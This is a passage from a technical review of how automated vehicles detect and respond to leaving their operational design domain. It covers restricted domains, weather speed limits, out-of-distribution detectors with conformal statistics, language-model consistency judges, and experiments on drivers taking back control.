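An ODD's limits assume that the vehicle is in working order. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2018) proposes shrinking the permitted domain when something breaks. The result is a restricted operational domain (ROD), a subset of the ODD that matches what the vehicle can still do.

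Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the design as two layers, one that drives and one that supervises. In the supervising layer, health monitors check the vehicle's components and report to an ROD manager, which works out the current restrictions. An ROD monitor checks whether the vehicle complies with them. A system supervisor then selects the driving mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

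The Waterloo researchers' example, as Brettin and colleagues retell it, is a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a vehicle can detect obstacles at 250 metres and is driving at 130 km/h, the highest speed its ODD allows. Its long-range radar fails at that speed, and the remaining sensors reach only 80 metres. The health monitor reports the loss. The manager calculates the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within 80 metres, which is about 78 km/h if it needs one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², and sets a limit of 75 km/h. The ROD monitor detects that the vehicle is over the new limit, and the supervisor selects a degraded mode. The vehicle slows to 75 km/h and can continue its trip, whereas without a restricted domain it might have had to stop on the motorway.

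The vehicle is nonetheless in danger for a few seconds. Slowing from 130 to 75 km/h takes nearly 4 seconds and 109 metres, and a full stop from 130 km/h would take 163 metres, twice the vehicle's reduced detection range. Brettin and colleagues avoid this by limiting the full ODD to conditions in which the degraded mode could still complete a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under that rule, this vehicle should never have been travelling at 130 km/h. The rule makes every trip slower, including those on which nothing fails.

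Some faults don't require restricting the ODD. Slides by Mut, of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of a vehicle that can brake with up to 3 kilonewtons of force, although its ODD requires no more than 2. A fault that reduces the maximum to 1.5 removes the situations that need harder braking from the ODD. If the fault had left 2.2, the ODD would have stayed the same because the vehicle could still brake as hard as required.

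The concept got as far as a prototype, which Colwell (2018) describes in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* and implemented for the university's research vehicle. The prototype showed that the parts can work together, but it did not measure how often the manager restricts too little or too late. Nolte and colleagues add that the Waterloo researchers left to future work the important step of feeding the monitoring results into the driving algorithms. This step would allow finer control than switching modes. For example, a planner that receives the 75 km/h limit can also keep the vehicle in the slow lane and avoid overtaking.

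Nolte and colleagues want the planner to adapt to the restrictions, but because its decisions can take seconds, they also say a separate fallback layer may have to handle critical errors. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a step in this direction on UNICARagil, a German research vehicle. One central monitor collects quality reports from components throughout the vehicle and passes its assessment directly to the module that chooses the vehicle's behaviour.

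A central monitor can also fail. In *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki, who co-wrote the Waterloo paper, sketches a vehicle with two channels, each with its own monitor, so that no single failure disables both. The second channel contains only a minimal fallback function. How much equipment such a backup needs depends on its task. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that continuing in a degraded mode requires different remaining capabilities from reaching a minimal-risk condition.

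### A speed limit for rain

In *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2022) built a framework with three modules, for weather, traffic rules and road defects. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", concerns hazards from a system's limitations even when nothing is broken.) Each module sends reference values, such as a maximum speed or a preferred lane, to the existing driving software, so engineers do not have to rebuild it for every new rule.

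The weather module sets a speed limit that lets the vehicle stop within the range of its lidar, a laser scanner. To find out how rain shortens that range, the researchers aimed a lidar at a whiteboard, a dummy and a car at distances of 15, 20 and 40 metres. They based the speed limits on the measurements of the car because it had the lowest reflectance.

| Rain | Calculated lidar range | Road friction coefficient | Speed limit |
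|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 m | 0.8 | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 mm/h | 90 m | 0.41 | 41 km/h |
| 8 mm/h | 105 m | 0.378 | 43 km/h |
| 16 mm/h | 120 m | 0.348 | 47 km/h |

Braking from 41 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.41 takes only about 16 metres. Most of the 90 metres comes from the pessimistic assumption that the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can throughout its response time, before it starts to brake.

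In the last two rows, the permitted speed rises as the rain gets heavier, even though the road gets more slippery, because the calculated lidar range grows. The range grows because the measured reflection from the car fell from 14 to 2 in light rain but was back up to 9 in heavy rain. Yu and colleagues do not explain this odd result. Something about the experiment, perhaps the way water ran off the car, may have distorted the light-rain reading. The ranges in the table are also extrapolated from a target only 40 metres away.

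The researchers then tested each module in simulation. In the first test, a vehicle aimed for 85% of the current speed limit. It reached that speed on a dry road after 6 seconds. When light rain began at 10 seconds, the limit fell from 60 to about 42 km/h and the vehicle slowed down. In the second, a car approached on a street without a centre line. The vehicle kept right, as Chinese law requires, when the traffic-rule module was running. Without the module, it swerved left into the path that the other driver might legally take. In the third, the road module detected a bump in lidar data, moved the vehicle one lane over and cut its reference speed by 40%.

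Each simulation shows the intended response to a single staged event. In the rain test, the limit dropped as soon as the rain began, so the simulation left out the delay in detecting it. Yu and colleagues did not count false alarms or missed exits, and left road tests to future work.

### Checking the present or the future

All the monitors described so far check current conditions. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, compared this with checking where the vehicle's current plan will lead. Their simulated vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They corrupted the high-level commands so that the planner might skip a checkpoint or route the vehicle through a restricted zone while still driving safely.

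Before the vehicle carries out a command, the predictive monitor simulates the next few steps. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane. Tsai and Hariri ran each method 108 times.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Runs entering a restricted zone | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
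| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Present state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicted states | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The present-state monitor intervened 30 times per run but led to no more completed missions than using no monitor. It often detected the problem too late to recover. Two standard safety methods, which check only for dangers such as collisions, detected none of the mission faults.

Looking further ahead helped up to a point. The vehicle completed 52% of missions when the monitor looked one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight. Longer forecasts might also cause more needless rejections. In runs without faults, the share of valid commands rejected rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. That drop is probably noise, because the completion rates in these runs are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests there may have been as few as six runs per setting.

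Tsai and Hariri attribute the remaining failures mainly to the fallback controller, which had already stepped in during all 30 failed runs but could not prevent the failure, most often in dense traffic. Detection was also part of the problem, because the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in 9 of the 30 runs.

A restricted zone resembles a geographical ODD limit, and the case for prediction is convincing for limits of that kind. The result applies less well to weather, because the zone's position was fixed and the faults were in the vehicle's own commands, whereas a monitor that predicts fog must forecast something it can barely measure.

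Neither this experiment nor the one by Yu and colleagues tested what happens when the monitor's readings are wrong, so they give no real figures for the detection delays and false-alarm rates that the theory depends on. They also do not show whether the written limits are right. If the limits in the rain table above are too high, a monitor could enforce them perfectly and still let the vehicle drive too fast in a downpour.

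### Advance notice from the road

A vehicle can learn about some conditions before its sensors reach them. Vreeswijk and colleagues propose that road authorities and other outside sources supply ODD attributes that the vehicle cannot measure itself, which they call distributed ODD attribute value awareness. In their example, an approaching vehicle may be unable to judge how thick a fog bank is, but a roadside weather station inside the fog can measure the visibility and transmit it. The ADS then compares the measurement with its own ODD.

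Suppose the station reports 120 metres of visibility, the ODD requires 150, and the fog is five kilometres ahead. At 130 km/h the vehicle will reach it in 2 minutes and 18 seconds. A Level 3 system can tell the driver when to expect to take over and repeat the alert several times. A driverless vehicle can turn off at an earlier junction, or a remote assistant can advise it to wait in a car park. If the report comes before departure, the operator can also delay the trip, change the route or send a vehicle with a wider ODD. If the vehicle finds out only seconds before reaching the fog, it may have no option but to stop.

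This approach works well for roadworks. Their locations change, so a stored map may not show them, but the authority usually plans them in advance. A tunnel is already on the map, so the useful information about it is temporary, such as a closed lane or a lower speed limit.

A monitor can also use data from other vehicles. The European patent application *Method and System for Estimation of an Operational Design Domain Boundary* (2023) describes a vehicle that uses its map to estimate where on its route it will leave its ODD. It then checks data from vehicles further ahead against its own ODD conditions and revises the estimate.

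In the CEDR project's scheme, the authority only provides information, and the ADS decides whether it can drive, because vehicles differ. Fog may stop a system with only cameras but not one with radar. Vreeswijk and colleagues infer that it is "highly improbable" that a mass of vehicles would stop at the same place and time. That seems optimistic for a fleet of identical vehicles, which would all reach their limits in the same fog. An earlier European project, TransAID, designed a service to spread takeover requests over time and space when several vehicles need them in the same area.

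Vehicles cannot yet rely on such messages. Vreeswijk and colleagues expect vehicles to get all their ODD information from on-board sensors in the near term, because the infrastructure is not ready. They also class any information that determines an ODD exit as safety-critical. If a weather station wrongly reports clear air, for example, a vehicle may drive into fog at full speed.

### Conditions that nobody can list or measure

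A common objection to written conditions is that a vehicle cannot practically measure them all. Shared sensing addresses this objection, and choosing better attributes also helps. Vreeswijk and colleagues mark rainfall in millimetres per hour in their list as probably much less useful than visibility in rain. The strange results of the lidar experiment also suggest this, since the amount of rain was a poor guide to how far away the lidar could detect a car.

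Another approach is to limit the vehicle to uses for which many conditions can be ensured in advance. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, present four strategies for ensuring that an ADS does not leave its ODD, and recommend use cases as a convenient way to apply a strategy to a group of conditions. For example, the operator of a shuttle on one fixed route can check lane widths and junctions once, so the shuttle need not measure them on every trip. This works less well for a private car that its owner may take anywhere.

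The objection that no list can be complete is harder to answer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and argues that tree-like lists are too simple for something as complex as an ODD. For instance, wet asphalt and a low sun may each be harmless but together produce glare that hides the lane markings. The paper aims only for tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

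*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft that land by camera, points out that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. They can hardly be expected, then, to write one for the conditions in which a learned component works. The paper argues that they can still set limits on position, speed and weather for the system as a whole, and notes that earlier researchers have translated such limits into requirements on the camera images.

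That reply is fair but incomplete, because the same paper acknowledges that the limits of the whole system can differ from those of its learned parts. A rule that excludes roadworks, for example, is useless if the vehicle does not recognise them, and this weakness has featured in robotaxi recalls. Rules about road types, speeds or weather also do not cover the lorry with the mirrored tank.

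## Tests on recorded and simulated driving: monitors that detect unfamiliar input

Other monitors need no written rules. They score how far the current sensor data differ from the training data of the vehicle's learned components, and raise an alarm when the score is high. Researchers have tested many of them on recorded and simulated driving, measuring false alarms and sometimes detection delay. Most of these tests, though, measured how well a monitor detects something other than an ODD exit.

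### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

One common score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Engineers train it only on ordinary driving images, so it rebuilds those well and usually rebuilds others badly. The score measures how hard an image is to rebuild, which has little to do with danger. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, show a simulated drive in which a speed-limit sign raised the score even though the weather was permitted.

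A monitor can instead use a network's internal features, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an image. Similar images tend to produce similar features, so the monitor scores a new image by the distance between its features and those of the training images.

Detecting disagreement requires at least two outputs to compare. If a camera network reports a lorry ahead and a lidar network does not, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

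The last approach is to monitor how the input changes over time. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of a clear road, each frame looks ordinary, so the fault is visible only across the sequence of frames.

### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen frame of the kind the monitor should catch scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary frame. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a vehicle has to use one, so many papers also report the false-positive rate at a fixed recall. This is the share of ordinary frames the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch, say, 95% of the frames it should catch.

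Neither figure depends on the order of the frames, so neither measures detection delay. Suppose fog lasts for 100 frames, or 10 seconds. One monitor misses the first 30 frames, and another misses 30 at random. Both have a recall of 70%, and they can have the same AUROC and false-positive rate. But the first monitor raises its alarm three seconds late, while the second raises its alarm within two frames nine times out of ten.

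### From a score to an alarm

Cai and Koutsoukos measured delay, and their method shows how to turn a raw score into an alarm. Their simulated car drove at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a controller used that estimate to brake. The network was trained on images with rain levels from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100.

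The first step gives each frame a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the frame is compared with the training images. One version of the monitor uses reconstruction error as the score. The other uses a network that maps all the training images close to a single central point, and the score is a new image's squared distance from that point.

A score of 40, say, means nothing by itself, so the second step compares it with the scores of 2,040 further ordinary images that the networks did not train on. This is inductive conformal prediction, and the extra images are the calibration set. The result is a p-value:

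p = (calibration images that score at least as high) / (all calibration images)

If 51 of the 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new frame, p is 0.025. When the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration images, p falls below 0.01 at most about 1% of the time, however good or bad the scoring network is. This guarantee makes conformal methods attractive, but when they are applied to single frames at 20 frames a second, it still allows up to 720 false alarms an hour.

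The third step therefore combines several p-values into one number, a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ [ε p₁^(ε−1)] × [ε p₂^(ε−1)] × … × [ε p_N^(ε−1)] dε

M grows when the p-values are small, like the winnings of a gambler who bets that they will be. Three ordinary values, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, give M = 0.39, while three small ones, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, give M = 34. If the p-values are independent and the frames are familiar, M averages 1, so it exceeds 100 at most 1% of the time.

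The final step determines whether to raise an alarm. The feature-distance version computes M over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames and raises an alarm when log M passes a threshold. The reconstruction version makes 5 to 20 slightly different copies of each frame, computes M from those copies, and feeds log M into a CUSUM total.

In 92 of 200 simulated runs, the rain increased gradually past 20. Both versions detected all 92, with 0 to 2 false alarms in the other 108 runs, depending on the settings. The average delay after the rain passed 20 was 18 to 20 frames for reconstruction error and 12 to 21 for feature distance. The car travels 16 to 28 metres during this delay of 0.6 to 1 second. The alarm was still useful, because in one run with heavy rain the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

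These are good results from a small test. The run the paper describes in detail lasted seven seconds, and if the others were similar, the 108 runs amount to about 13 minutes of ordinary driving. Zero false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a true rate of one every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay under 25 frames, and they mention no separate runs for the final count. Making 20 copies of a frame took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. Making ten copies took 37 milliseconds and detected the rain about as fast. The feature-distance version took about 2 milliseconds.

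The other test used a network that steers directly from camera images. An attacker had painted black lines on the road to mislead it. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, including 36 in which the car did not crash. The paper does not report detection delays or false alarms for this test, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored just as well.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

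The conformal guarantee requires the calibration images and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with cards dealt from a shuffled pack. Video frames do not meet this requirement because they are correlated.

A monitor can then meet a guarantee of "at most 1% of frames" with 720 alarms spread over every hour, or with no alarms on 99 trips and an alarm that lasts for the whole of the hundredth.

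Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem and note that on video the martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions. They therefore use a short window, arguing that if frames arrive much faster than the scene changes, the differences between neighbouring frames are mostly random noise. This makes the frames in a window exchangeable with one another, but they also have to be exchangeable with calibration images from other drives. Twenty consecutive frames of the same odd road sign will still produce 20 small p-values. The reconstruction version has a similar weakness because its copies all come from one frame.

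The results suggest that dependence between frames matters. With a 20-frame window and a threshold of 16, M has to exceed e¹⁶, or about 9 million, to raise an alarm. If the frames had been independent, the chance of any false alarm in the 108 ordinary runs would have been at most about 0.2%, but one occurred.

### Scoring a clip instead of a frame

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) changed the nonconformity score to a network's error in identifying how a video clip was altered. The detector takes a clip of 16 frames and, at random, plays it at double speed, shuffles it, reverses all or half of it, or leaves it alone. A network trained on ordinary clips then predicts which of these was done, with low error on familiar driving and high error on unfamiliar driving. The detector repeats this 20 times and combines the 20 p-values. Because the score depends on the order of the frames,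 it can reveal a frozen camera or a skidding car, which detectors that score single frames largely miss.

The researchers took only one calibration clip from each recorded drive so that the clips would be independent. The guarantee still covers only one clip at a time. Covering a whole sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every clip. That is too slow for a moving vehicle, so CODiT reuses the same sets. On real driving, the average false-alarm rate matched the target, but the lowest target tested was 5% of clips. At ten new clips a second, that rate would falsely flag 1,800 clips an hour.

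Kaur and colleagues compared four detectors on 27 simulated drives. The drives were set in clear daylight, and image-editing software gradually added bad weather or darkness. The table gives each detector's AUROC and, in brackets, its average detection delay, measured in clips. Each threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary clips raise no alarm.

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
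| Cai and Koutsoukos | 0.520 (33) | 0.532 (not given) | 0.509 (73) |
| Another autoencoder | 0.410 (20) | 0.975 (0.3) | 0.956 (4) |
| Motion between frames | 0.861 (5) | 0.959 (0) | 0.751 (85) |
| CODiT | 0.997 (0) | 0.967 (0) | 0.989 (1.4) |

The detector that had caught every rainy run in its designers' own test did little better than chance in this one. Rival researchers ran it, with different images and training data, but the drop is still a reason not to trust any of these figures outside the test that produced them.

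The table also shows that AUROC predicts delay poorly. In snow, the detector with the highest AUROC was not the fastest. At night, the motion detector had a far better AUROC than Cai and Koutsoukos's detector but took longer to raise an alarm. Delays also mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged 5% of clips at random would have raised an alarm after about 20 clips, sooner than either of these two detectors.

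### Missed objects in lidar data

The most recent work has shifted towards detecting whether the vehicle's perception is failing right now. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, October 2026) monitors a network that finds road users in lidar data. For every frame, it computes five simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum, from each channel of the network's internal features. A small second network uses these statistics over four frames, or 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the lidar network has just missed something.

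The researchers tested the monitor on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second recordings. They counted a frame as an error if the lidar network missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-positive rate at 95% recall from 81.8% to 75.9%.

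At that setting, TRIM catches 872 of the 918 errors but also flags about 3,870 frames that contain none. Only 18% of its alarms are real, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. The test recordings total 50 minutes, so TRIM averages more than one false alarm a second. Even with a threshold that catches only half the errors, it flags 24% of the frames without errors.

The lidar network's own confidence did slightly worse than chance as a warning of missed objects, with an AUROC of 0.436 (chance is 0.5). Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, so they also contain some object that the network detects with high confidence.

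TRIM can also predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. The researchers say these figures do not measure warning time before an event begins. If the network is already missing a parked car, it will probably still be missing it half a second later, so a correct prediction is not necessarily an early warning. The researchers recommend TRIM as one source of evidence among several, which seems right. TRIM adds very little computing time, 0.16 milliseconds per frame for the second network.

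### What it costs to miss fewer objects in bad weather

Instead of raising an alarm, a vehicle can make its object detector less strict. A camera network draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a confidence score, and the vehicle ignores boxes that score below some threshold. Lowering the threshold in fog recovers some missed objects but also adds boxes where there is no object. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (November 2026) measured this increase in false boxes for a standard network, YOLOv8x.

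Researchers used a conformal method to find, for each kind of weather, the strictest threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects within 20%. On DAWN, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, these thresholds met the limit in all four conditions and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. On night images from another collection, BDD100K, meeting the 20% limit produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, too many for a vehicle to brake for them all.

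Taylor and colleagues propose letting the engineer decide how bad a missed object is relative to a false box. If it is λ times as bad, the vehicle should keep every box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), or 9.1% when λ = 10. This is the rule for needless stops and missed exits, applied to boxes. The proposal has not yet been fully evaluated, but in an early result on DAWN's fog images, boxes that the method rated at about 9% were real 17% of the time. The probabilities were too low in fog, so the vehicle would discard boxes it should keep.

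The conformal version also requires the weather as an input. The researchers tried to estimate it from the camera images, but their estimators could not reliably detect fog. For a vehicle whose ODD excludes fog, that failure matters more than the number of boxes.

### Driving models that explain themselves

Some new driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, produce a sentence describing what they are going to do along with the path the car will follow. If the sentence describes a lane change to the left but the path goes straight, something has gone wrong. A monitor can check for this mismatch without knowing what the road looks like.

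In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested such monitors on Alpamayo's output in a simulator built from real drives. They labelled 150 pairs of sentence and path by hand. In 50 pairs, the sentence was unreliable, usually because it described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100, the path did not match the sentence.

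A simple monitor translates the sentence and the path into manoeuvres from a fixed list and compares them. The others give both to an AI model, the judge, which rates how well they agree. Judges did much better when they also received the path's position relative to the lane, because without it, following a bend to the right looks like moving right. The table shows the results with lane data.

| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per check |
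|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed list, no lane data) | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Of the judges whose speed was measured, only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, is nearly fast enough to check every plan, and it has the most false alarms. DeepSeek could check one plan in 38. The researchers point out that successive plans overlap, so checking every one may be unnecessary. With Qwen as the judge, they also tried raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row. This increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

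A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and the monitors with lane data flagged seven of them whichever judge they used. They also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths. The researchers also ran SelfOracle, an older monitor based on reconstruction error. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and raised 16 false alarms, while the other flagged none and raised three false alarms. Of 15 further unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, SelfOracle flagged one or two, and the monitors with lane data flagged seven to ten. How unfamiliar an image looked was therefore a poor guide to whether the planned path was unsafe, though the exact proportions are uncertain because there were so few unsafe cases.

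People removed the 50 unreliable sentences before this test. A vehicle would have to remove such sentences itself while driving, and nobody has shown how it could.

### Two staged scenes in a car park

Fewer tests use a real car. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026, *Connected Dependability Cage*) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with two monitors and drove it in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. One monitor compares the objects detected by a camera network with those detected by a lidar network. It compares them only within a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed, so that a disagreement about a distant object does not stop the car. The other monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar objects or behaviour.

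To test the first monitor, the researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote among several networks, but the test car had only two, so their disagreement left no majority and stopping was the only sensible response.

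In the second test, a person lay in the road. The training data had included pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the system on the recording and repeated the scene, and the monitor raised no alarm, as intended. The road, weather and person were the same both times. Only the training data had changed, which shows that this monitor measures how familiar the input is, not whether the vehicle is inside its ODD.

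Both scenes went as planned. Aslam and colleagues judged them qualitatively and did not count false alarms or measure delays. They also did not test the planned switch from the learned networks to a simpler, rule-based perception system, which is meant to keep the car driving after an alarm.

### Is unfamiliar input a sign of an ODD exit?

None of these tests started the clock when a vehicle breached a written ODD. Some come closer than others.

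| Test | What the monitor had to detect | Is that an ODD exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and Koutsoukos, braking | Rain above the training range | Yes, if the ODD has the same rain limit |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, steering | Lines painted to mislead the network | No, an attack |
| Kaur and colleagues, weather and night | Conditions missing from the training data | Yes, if the ODD excludes them |
| Kaur and colleagues, frozen camera | A repeated image | No, a fault |
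| Yatbaz and colleagues | Road users missed by the lidar network | No, a perception error |
| Taylor and colleagues | Road users missed by the camera network | No, a perception error |
| Yu and colleagues, language | A path that contradicts the stated plan | No, a planning error |
| Aslam and colleagues | Conflicting networks, or a person lying down | No, a perception error or unfamiliar input |

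Whether the two "yes, if" rows count depends on how closely the training data match the ODD, and researchers disagree about how far to rely on that match. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) says that out-of-distribution detection should recognise when a system has left its ODD. Its example is a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign is outside the ODD and also unlike anything in the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar images has a fair chance of catching it.

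The main objection comes from the same survey, which describes a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign is unfamiliar but inside the ODD, so an alarm would wrongly indicate that the vehicle had left the ODD. Hodge and colleagues handle this by using "out-of-distribution" broadly, for anything that is outside the ODD, that the training data cover too thinly, or that the model failed to learn. This is reasonable for a survey, but a vehicle cannot determine from such an alarm which of the three has happened, and the right response may depend on which it is.

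*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of monitor. ODD monitors check operating conditions, out-of-distribution monitors detect unusual input within the ODD, and a third group detects signs that the model is making a mistake, even on familiar input. The paper puts any monitor that reads a network's internal features in the third group, which would include TRIM, because those features combine the effects of an unusual image with those of the network's errors in interpreting it.

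The paper draws the familiar data as a region entirely inside the ODD, on the grounds that engineers should collect training data to match the ODD. In its own case study, however, only 64% of the 12,212 training images for an aircraft that detects runways by camera were inside the ODD. The researchers removed the rest, because a detector trained on the full set would have treated images from outside the ODD as familiar.

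With those images removed, the aircraft study provides the best evidence that detecting unfamiliar input can help. The ODD required clear weather, but the rule-based monitor used only the aircraft's position and attitude, so it could not detect fog. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges. It flagged 19% of the original test images. With artificial fog added, it flagged 40% in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in thick fog.

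The paper classes two thirds of the images with thick fog as needless rejections, because the runway detector still worked on them. But the ODD excluded fog, so every alarm on these images was correct as a warning that the input was outside the ODD.

On the original images, the three monitors together cut the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images, which the paper concludes is still too many for a safety-critical system. The monitors mostly caught different errors, which supports using them side by side.

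Unfamiliar input is therefore a usable sign of an ODD exit only when the training data match the ODD and the exit changes what the sensors record. Fog beyond the permitted limit can meet both requirements, but the end of a traffic jam, for a system restricted to jams, may meet neither. A rule about speed or traffic works much better for exits like that, and a rule should always take precedence where the vehicle can measure the ODD condition.

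A design can also combine the two. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. A probability model takes in measured conditions such as fog and lighting, along with uncertainty about the network and its data, and estimates how far the car can trust its object detector at that moment. The estimate can then fall in thick fog even if the training data included plenty of fog.

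### Rare exits are missing from the data

Test sets contain unfamiliar conditions far more often than ordinary driving does. In the braking test, 46% of the runs included unfamiliar rain. At the settings that gave two false alarms, 98% of the alarms were real. That share would be far lower on the road, where vehicles leave their operational design domain much less often.

The recordings are also too short. All 1,000 scenes of nuScenes add up to less than six hours, and verifying a rate of one false alarm per 100 hours takes 300 hours. A 20-second scene can show only a small part of the change when fog thickens over ten minutes. DAWN consists of separate photographs, so it can't be used to measure delay.

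Simulators can produce any number of exits on demand, but a simulated exit may differ from a real one in ways that make the monitor look more effective than it is. The rain in the braking test changed only the picture, not the road's grip. In the simulator that Yu and colleagues used, images became distorted when the car strayed from the path of the original recording, which would not happen on a real road. They note that these distortions raise SelfOracle's score and so help it detect a car that is off course.

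Test designers also choose the conditions for simulated exits in advance. Detecting unfamiliar input is attractive because it might catch conditions nobody thought of, and a test with fog, snow and darkness cannot show whether it does.

Manufacturers could fill part of this gap without adding risk by running a monitor silently in human-driven vehicles and counting its alarms. To measure the delay as well, they would need an independent record of when each exit happened, such as the log of a roadside visibility sensor.

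## Experiments with drivers: handing control back to a person

When a Level 3 vehicle's monitor raises an alarm, the fallback-ready user has to stop whatever they are doing and drive. Researchers have measured how long this takes in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a simulated car that drives itself, and the researchers give them something else to do, such as a task on a tablet. The car then issues a takeover request a fixed number of seconds before it would hit an obstacle or reach some other limit. This interval is called the time budget. The researchers record how quickly the participant responds and how well they drive afterwards, including how hard they brake and whether they check their mirrors.

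*“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an early and influential experiment. Thirty-two BMW employees rode along a simulated motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the system issued a takeover request just as the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed an accident. Half the participants were 5 seconds from the accident and half were 7. A comparison group drove the same road manually, with no warning.

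The takeover time ended at the first deliberate input, which the researchers defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after automation | 15 | 13 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
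| Average peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two extra seconds waited at least one second longer before acting, and still braked or swerved about three times as hard as the manual drivers. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before moving into the next lane, which happened to be empty.

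Acceleration did not differ statistically significantly between the 5-second and 7-second time budgets. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that drivers perform worse after automation than it gives that 7 seconds is better than 5.

Seven seconds became a common time budget for drivers to take back control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and tabulated eleven studies that recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the eleven, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those studies cannot show where extra time stops helping.

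### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

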